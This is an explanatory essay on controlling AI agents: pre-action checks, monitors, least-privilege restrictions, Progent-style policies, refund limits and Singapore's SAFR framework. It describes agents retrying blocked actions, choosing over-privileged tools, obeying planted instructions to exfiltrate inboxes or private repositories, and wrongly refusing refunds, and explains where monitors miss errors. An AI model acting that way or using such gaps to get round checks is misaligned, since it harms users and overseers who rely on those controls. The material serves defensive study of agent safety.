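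More careful reasoning about the same text doesn't solve this. Ray proves that for a single decision, every judge faces a trade-off between missing violations and blocking sound actions, and that no combination of judges with the same information can do better than the best trade-off that information allows. Additional information can make a better trade-off possible.

Wu and colleagues obtained more information by first running the command in a disposable setting. Their system, CAPER, saves a copy of the agent's working environment, disconnects the network, then runs the command and records what it does. It gives a model a short report of the files that changed, the connections the command attempted and any protected files it read, such as those holding passwords. CAPER keeps the result if the model approves; otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

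This design also prevents the action's effects, at least on local files, from changing after approval, because the command runs only once and the judge reviews the results before they become permanent.

The researchers tested CAPER on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. When the model judged only the text of the conversation, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With CAPER's report of the command's observed effects, it blocked 1% of the twins, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When the model instead predicted the effects from the files involved, harm fell to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins, so observation mainly helped it recognise which actions were safe.

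Wu and colleagues also compared CAPER with YoloFS, which shows the agent its changes after each command and lets it undo them, so this is close to a direct comparison of checking before and after an action takes effect. With YoloFS, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. The agent never undid anything in 36 of the dangerous tasks, and 33 of those ended in harm. In another benchmark, where harm could also come from leaked credentials, YoloFS did slightly worse than no approval system (21.2% of tasks ended in harm, against 19.7%), because nobody can recall a password once the agent has sent it. With CAPER, 6.7% of tasks in that benchmark ended in harm. However, YoloFS ran in a different harness from CAPER, and Wu and colleagues built the benchmark with the harmless twins themselves.

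CAPER disconnects the network during a trial so that a trial payment can't become a real one, but the trial then can't show how the bank would respond. A trial would have shown the PocketOS agent's attempt to contact Railway, but not the deletion itself. CAPER also covers only shell commands, and an attacker could write a program that waits until after the trial to do harm.

### When misses add up

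A miss rate that seems low for one action can be high over many. If a check catches a share *c* of dangerous actions and its misses are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* dangerous actions gets through is

1 − *c*ⁿ.

If a check catches 89% of dangerous actions, as in Anthropic's August test, the chance that it misses at least one of five is 1 − 0.89⁵, or 44%. At the 83% from March, the chance is 61%. The check would have to catch about 99% of dangerous actions to keep it below 5%. Five dangerous actions may be rare in a single session, but an organisation with hundreds of agents could have that many in a day.

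Misses often aren't independent. If the same vague sentence from the user could mislead the classifier about all five actions, they may all get through or all be caught. In the extreme case, the chance that at least one gets through is only 11%, but then all five do. The expected number that get through is 0.55, the same as if the misses were independent.

Blocking an action can also lead the agent to make further attempts. Auto mode tells the agent not to work around a block, but suppose an agent tries a dangerous action in several ways anyway, and the classifier has an 89% chance of catching each attempt. There is then a 30% chance that one attempt gets through before three blocks in a row return control to the user. For this reason, Ray argues, testing a check on a fixed list of actions can't fully show how it will perform once its blocks influence what the agent does next.

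### Harmless steps and predicted violations

Steps that are each acceptable can still do harm in sequence. For example, an agent may read a confidential customer list, summarize it and email the summary to a supplier. A check that evaluates each step separately would allow all three.

Part of the answer, as with the automaton for payments, is to give the check a memory. A rule could say that once the agent has read a confidential file, it may not send anything outside the company. The check then needs to store only whether the agent has read such a file. But it would block the agent at the last step, when most of the work is done and there may be no good alternative.

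A monitor that predicts a violation has to act while it can still steer the agent back. *Agents as Software* (2026) notes that a monitor can do this after some errors, for example by asking for missing evidence or updating old data, but not after the agent has sent an email or submitted an order.

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, built such a monitor. A language model reads each step and reports which relevant events have occurred, and a logical program tracks what the rule still requires. For example, a rule might forbid an agent from shipping a product until payment is confirmed. At each step the program checks whether payment is confirmed. If it is, the rule is satisfied. If it isn't and the agent ships, the agent has broken the rule. If payment isn't confirmed and the agent doesn't ship, the same rule carries over to the next step.

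This division helps because language models can be poor at following rules about order over a long run. In one experiment, models had to decide whether one event eventually followed another. The smaller models became less accurate when the events were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy approached chance at longer gaps. The strongest models handled this simple rule well but had similar trouble with a complicated one.

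To predict violations, the monitor has the agent's model generate several possible versions of the next three steps. It counts how many of them break a rule and intervenes if the share is too high. Alamdari and colleagues tried three interventions:

- generate five alternatives for the next step and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations;
- add a reminder to the prompt that states what the rule still requires;
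- let another copy of the model choose the step, with instructions to follow the rules and ignore the task.

One of the test environments shows why prediction can help. An agent delivers packages by truck, and it can reach a package only if the spaces nearer the door are empty. Suppose package 1 must arrive before package 3. If the agent loads package 1 at the back and package 3 by the door, it breaks no rule. But at the next stop package 3 is easier to unload, and the agent may deliver it first. A monitor that predicts the agent's later actions could flag the loading plan before the truck leaves.

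In this environment and two others, a cooking game and a set of science tasks, at least one of the interventions reduced violations for every model tested. The agents' task performance didn't fall significantly. This is encouraging, but the environments were simulations with clearly defined events, and Alamdari and colleagues avoided models so capable that they rarely committed violations.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) predicts violations from a table of probabilities, which can take much less computation than generating possible futures at every step. Its monitor keeps a running description of how risky the agent's situation has become, updates it for each proposed action and looks up how likely a violation is within a set number of steps. Fixed rules update the description in 85% of steps, and a language model handles the rest. If the risk is too high, the monitor can block the action, warn the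 agent, suggest a safer alternative or ask a person.

Both methods depend on recognising events correctly. In the truck environment, the models in Alamdari and colleagues' study identified events with an accuracy of only 77–79%, compared with 87–99% in the other two environments. A monitor that misses a payment or a confidential file will apply the rule to an incomplete history. The simulated futures also come from the same model and text as the agent's real next step. If the agent wrongly treats a storage volume as part of the staging environment, its simulated futures will probably contain the same error, and the monitor can detect the danger only if it gets information about the volume's contents from another source.

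## Restricted privileges

Monitors, reviewers and pre-action checks can respond to a bad action only if they detect it. Restricting an agent's privileges makes some actions impossible, which limits the harm even if nobody notices the error.

Let *M* be the largest loss that one error could cause with the agent's permissions, and let coverage, *c*, be the share of serious errors that people catch and correct. If a caught error causes no loss, the average loss per serious error is at most (1 − *c*)*M*. With the 66% coverage from the earlier example, this limit is 34% of *M*, though a single missed error can still cause a loss of *M*. Halving *M* halves both the limit on the average loss and the worst-case loss. Coverage would have to rise to 83% to halve the limit through better detection, and the worst-case loss would stay the same.

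Restrictions overlap with pre-action checks, because software still has to compare each action with the agent's permissions. But a pre-action check involves judging whether a particular deletion is right, while a restriction can rule out all deletions in advance, so nobody has to understand the particular case.

### Principles from 1975

The standard principles come from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial on preventing the unauthorised use or modification of stored information. The best known, *least privilege*, is to give every program and user only the permissions the job requires.

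Three other principles make least privilege work in practice. *Fail-safe defaults* mean that an agent starts with no access and each permission needs a reason. A forgotten permission is easier to notice than a forgotten prohibition in a system that allows everything else, because the agent fails at something it should be able to do and somebody complains. The forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed until the agent does damage. *Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object. A limit on an agent's refund tool achieves little if the agent can also edit the payments database directly. *Separation of privilege* means that an action requires two keys held by different parties, as with a bank's safe-deposit box.

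Organisations have known these principles for half a century but seldom follow them closely. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which accounts in cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, the code-hosting service. Human employees have excess permissions partly because adjusting their access for every task would take a lot of staff time. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and choose the permissions before the work begins.

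Agents don't reliably restrict themselves. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose a tool with more privileges than they needed in more than 30% of cases. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to avoid authority that its task didn't need, and reduced such errors from 4.56% to 0.79%. They conclude that this doesn't replace permission gates and sandboxes. Training makes an agent less likely to misuse a permission but doesn't remove the permission, so *M* stays the same.

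### Mechanisms and their upkeep

The common mechanisms limit different kinds of harm, and each takes work to maintain.

| Mechanism | What it prevents | What can still happen | What it costs to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Changing or deleting data | The agent copies data to the wrong place | A separate arrangement for tasks that need to write |
| Short-lived token for one task | Use after the task or on other resources | Any harm the token permits before it expires | A service that issues and revokes tokens, and some tasks that stall |
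| Sandbox (a closed environment for the agent's work) | Changes to anything outside | People take faulty work out of it | Copies of data and tools that stay close to the real ones |
| Spending and rate limits | Losses above the limit | Losses below the limit | Adjustments when legitimate demand changes |
| Separate credentials for deletion | Deletion with the agent's own login | The agent overwrites good data with bad | A person or service to carry out genuine deletions |
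| Backups the agent can't reach | Permanent loss of data already backed up | Loss of newer data, and an interruption | Storage and regular practice in restoring |

In a GitHub example from Parkinson and colleagues, a coding assistant that connects with an older type of access token gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work in any repository open to its user. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository. In a reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token for reading one repository would have prevented this. But if the user's next task is to fix a failing build, the agent needs to write code, which that token doesn't allow.

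GitHub can already issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. An hour is far longer than a destructive command takes, so expiry does little to stop an error during the task. It helps more with old tokens that people leave in files. The PocketOS agent, for example, found its token in an unrelated file, and an expired one would have been useless. Revoking a token early also takes time to have effect, because other systems may have stored it and requests already sent may still go through.

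Separate deletion credentials protect data only if the agent can't find those credentials. They also don't stop an agent that can edit records from replacing a customer's record with a blank one, which does the same damage as deleting it. A safer permission lets the agent add a new version of a record without removing the old one.

Backups limit how much data an error can destroy, but they don't prevent the error or help with leaked data. If a company backs up its data every six hours, a deletion can permanently destroy at most six hours of new data, provided the agent can't log in to the backup system or shorten its retention period.

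### A limit on refunds

Suppose a customer-service agent can issue refunds of up to $200, one a minute, and an error makes it approve requests it should refuse. If a monitor raises an alarm and someone stops the agent after two hours, it may have issued 120 refunds and lost the company up to $24,000. With a limit of 50 refunds a day, the company can lose at most $10,000 a day, even if nobody detects the error.

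In general, if the agent can pay out *v* per refund and *r* refunds a minute, someone stops it after *T* minutes, and the daily limit is *n*, then the loss on the first day is at most

*v* × min(*rT*, *n*).

| Time until someone stops the agent | Largest loss without a limit | Largest loss with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 2 hours | $24,000 | $10,000 |
| 1 day | $288,000 | $10,000 |
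| 1 week | $2,016,000 | $70,000 |

The agent needs 50 minutes to reach the limit, so the limit matters only if the monitor is slow or misses the error. Even then, the limit doesn't stop the error, and the company keeps losing up to $10,000 a day until someone notices. But it gives the company time to find the error by slower methods, such as a weekly comparison of refunds with orders.

How refunds are counted affects how well the limit works. If the count resets at midnight, the agent can issue 50 refunds just before midnight and 50 just after, for a loss of $20,000 in 100 minutes. Counting over the previous 24 hours avoids this. If the company runs ten copies of the agent, each with its own limit, the worst case is $100,000 a day, so the limit should apply to all of them together. The count also has to be stored where the agent can't change it.

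A limit on the total amount refunded can be tighter than a limit on the number of refunds. If a typical refund is $40, 50 refunds usually come to about $2,000. A daily limit of $3,000 leaves room for a busy day and reduces the worst case from $10,000 to $3,000.

A daily limit on refunds can delay valid ones when demand rises. If a faulty product leads to 300 valid requests in a day and the agent can handle only 50, the other 250 customers wait unless staff take over. An agent that approves bad requests can also use up the day's allowance within the first hour, leaving nothing for customers who are owed money. Parkinson and colleagues describe a similar weakness in limits on permissions, which an attacker can exhaust to block legitimate work. They treat this as a problem of availability, not safety, which is fair for refunds but less so for an agent that orders medicine, where a delay could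 harm patients.

### Permissions for each task

Fixed limits suit an agent that always does the same job. A general assistant is harder to restrict because, as *SkillScope* (2026) points out, the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. Sending email is necessary if the user wants to write to Alice, but not if the user wants a summary of unread messages.

Permissions can also be more or less detailed, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes several levels. For example, a refund agent could be allowed to see the refund tool but not the one that changes prices, to issue refunds only when a complaint is open, and to pay only to the original card. The tool could also hide card numbers from the agent, and any second agent that drafts apologies would have no access to refunds.

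*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sets such permissions automatically. Before the agent begins, a language model reads the user's request and writes a policy, a list of permitted tools with conditions on how the agent may use them. A program then checks every tool call against the policy and blocks any that the policy does not permit.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the policy permits only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack to the policy. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model narrows the policy to posts to that account. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker.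 The agent tries to obey, but the program blocks the call because no rule permits sending email.

The updates are the weak point, because the model has to read outside text to write them. Progent therefore checks each update with a solver of the kind that VIGIL uses. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* permits, the solver tests whether the new policy *P*′ satisfies

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

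If a new policy permits nothing that the old one didn't, Progent applies it immediately. Otherwise, the update needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions cannot expand, even if planted text has misled the model that writes the policies.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on two benchmarks of agents exposed to planted instructions. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel and office work, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. With a cruder defence that removed whole tools instead of restricting how agents could use them, agents completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded.

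Progent approved every expansion automatically in these tests, so the results show that the model wrote good policies but give little evidence of how much protection approval adds. The initial policy alone reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Only 6% of updates needed approval, and no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and each of those updates. But that test assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never, for example, allow payments to arbitrary recipients, and people who approve most of what they see would do worse.

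*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes an earlier version of Progent, noting that its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies and that malicious text from a tool could lead an update to loosen those policies. The solver detects such an update, but someone still has to refuse it.

Noyan's experiment tested restrictions on 600 invented office tasks from six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needs. Noyan weights each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, and an agent with all 15 has a score of 31. Limits based on the department's role reduced that score by 27.9%. Adding a small language model trained to predict the needed permissions from the task description raised the reduction to 84.4%.

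Noyan also compared the small model with Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general model, on 100 test tasks. At the same thresholds, the two models made different mistakes.

| | Small trained model | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one unnecessary permission | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks without at least one necessary permission | 21% | 11% |

Before the experiment, Noyan set a standard for practical use that required fewer than 10% of tasks to lack a necessary permission and average precision to be at least 90%. No version met both conditions. An agent that lacks a permission can ask for it and may still complete the task, but someone would have to judge about 2,100 such requests per 10,000 tasks with the small model and about 1,100 with Claude Haiku.

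The 84.4% is also inflated, because it counts every removed permission as a success, including those the task needed. An agent with no permissions would score 100%. The experiment used only task descriptions and labels, with no working agent and no attacks. It does show why a reduction in risk means little without the number of tasks that the restriction blocks. The survey of authorisation systems similarly argues that researchers have no agreed criteria for judging least privilege and should also measure wrongful denials and the burden on users.

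### Failures that nobody predicted

The force of Srikumar and Nguyen's objection, that constraints alone assume predictable failures, depends on what the designers have to predict.

Restricting an agent's privileges doesn't require predicting the cause of an error, as the example of an agent without an administrator's login showed. In one of Srikumar and Nguyen's examples, a hidden instruction in a webpage directed Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, to a user's banking site to extract login details. If Comet had been able to open only the sites needed for a task unrelated to banking, the instruction would have failed without anyone having to foresee it.

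The designers still have to predict which effects would be harmful and how an agent could cause them, which is difficult. For example, an agent without an email tool may still be able to leak a customer's name by requesting a web address that contains it. If the designers list forbidden routes, the restriction fails if they miss one. A fail-safe default is better because it blocks every route not on a permitted list, but even a permitted route can have uses that nobody considered.

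The objection is strongest for wrong actions within the permitted range. If the agent pays $150 to a customer who is owed nothing, it has broken no limit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in Progent. They excluded two attacks from the travel tasks because they steered the agent to a different but legitimate hotel. The agent needs permission to book hotels, so a rule that permits the right booking may permit the wrong one too. Restrictions also can't make an agent act, so an agent that wrongly refuses every refund stays within its limits.

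These errors need to be detected, but a runtime monitor may miss them. A wrong refund of $150 looks much like a correct one, and behavioural monitors tend to miss errors that look like ordinary work. Comparing refunds with the order records would be more reliable. The limit makes this easier, because someone can check 50 refunds at the end of the day, but not the 1,440 the agent could otherwise issue.

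### Needs that change during a task

Often nobody knows what permissions a task requires until the work has begun. For example, an agent has to read the code before anyone can tell which part of a failing build needs to change. Giving the agent broad access at the start leaves it with rights it may never use, but with narrow access it has to stop and ask whenever it needs more.

Parkinson and colleagues propose what they call *elastic least privilege*. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others, within bounds set by its owner, for a limited time. Each borrowed permission uses up points from a budget that refills slowly. Leaving out a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is

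*s* × (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …),

where each *w* is the power of one borrowed permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The multiplier *s* depends on three risky conditions, which are exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to change or send things outside. It is 1.5 if one condition is present and 3 if two are. The system never permits all three.

In one example, an agent that already reads public comments has to fix a build. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 points a minute. Reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 points a minute, with a higher multiplier because writing to a public repository adds an outside channel. An agent that has both permissions for 20 minutes uses 240 points. If it reads for six minutes, then adds write access for the six-minute repair, it uses 93, including a small surcharge.

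Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the proposal in an experiment, and they chose its numbers for illustration. They don't know whether agents would consider how many points an action uses or, if they did, whether they would save points by doing the task badly. The budget would still limit how much extra access an agent can hold and for how long. They acknowledge that this doesn't limit harm, since an agent can disclose a secret within seconds.

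### Permissions that accumulate and combine

Permissions tend to accumulate because adding one solves an immediate problem, while removing one might break something. If each of 20 tasks adds a permission and nobody removes any, the agent ends up with 20 permissions that it never needed all at once. Temporary permissions instead expire unless someone renews them. Parkinson and colleagues propose that the owner consider making a permission permanent if the agent keeps borrowing it, and consider removing a permanent one that the agent no longer uses. They warn that frequent use shows a permission is useful but not that it is safe to hold permanently, and that a series of reasonable additions can still leave an agent with too much access.

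Permissions that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together. The programmer Simon Willison calls one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can follow an instruction planted in the untrusted content, collect the private data and send it out. Checking combinations by hand soon becomes impractical, since even Noyan's 15 permissions form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three.

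Noyan tested bans on combining three pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. The bans removed no further permissions when the trained model had already narrowed them for the task. Noyan then applied the bans to all the permissions that a department's role allowed, as a fallback in case an attacker bypassed the model. In three departments, the bans reduced the risk score by 11.5–13.6% but blocked 6%, 22% and 31% of legitimate tasks.

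Nearly all of this loss was avoidable. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the banned pair. The agent lost web access only because its role also included reading a database or uploaded files. Noyan suggests applying the ban only when the agent tries to use the second permission after the first, but hasn't tested this.

Like the earlier rule about confidential files, such a ban must account for what the agent has already read, even after its permission to read the source has expired. In a simulation by Parkinson and colleagues, a planted instruction leads an agent to collect private code and try to publish it. The system blocks the attempt both while the agent has access to the code and after that access ends. The rule prevents the leak, but the agent still reads eight private repositories.

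The same rule would block a user who legitimately wants to move private code into a public repository, unless the owner grants an exception. It can also fail if the agent passes the data to an unrelated agent that is free to publish. Parkinson and colleagues therefore make any helpers an agent creates inherit its restrictions, but they acknowledge that their system can't track data beyond the agent and its helpers.

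### Singapore's framework for financial agents

Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) is a framework that combines restrictions with escalation to people. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, helped develop it and published it with banks and technology companies on 3 July 2026. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is for agents that act on their own, for example by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit.

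Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that the framework is needed because AI agents can work too fast for people to intervene in practice. Financial institutions therefore need safeguards that keep the agents within mandates and risk limits set beforehand. The law firm WongPartnership summarises SAFR as covering how an institution authorises an agent's actions, when it brings in a person, and what it records about each decision. All three steps come before the action takes effect.

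For the refund agent, such an arrangement could mean a mandate to pay up to $200 to the original card, up to 50 times a day. Software would check each refund against the mandate before payment and send anything larger or unusual to an employee. Each record would contain the customer's request, the order, the rule that applied and the decision. If the company later found that the agent had paid the wrong people, it could use the records to identify those people and revise the mandate.

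SAFR isn't binding. Baker McKenzie (2026), another law firm, notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what MAS expects from the institutions it supervises. SAFR shows how a regulator and the industry think these controls could fit together, but it doesn't yet provide evidence that they work.

Keeping mandates up to date may be the hardest part. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, reports asking a senior banker whether a bank could revise an agent's mandate immediately when circumstances change. The banker found the question difficult and said it needed more analysis. Pan argues that agents act much faster than people can change the rules that govern them. This delay is a problem when a mandate has to become stricter, for example during a fraud, but it is useful when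 someone wants to loosen one, because a mandate that software can expand in seconds offers little protection against an error in that software. Progent's rule for updates would suit both cases, since it applies tighter limits immediately and holds looser ones for approval.
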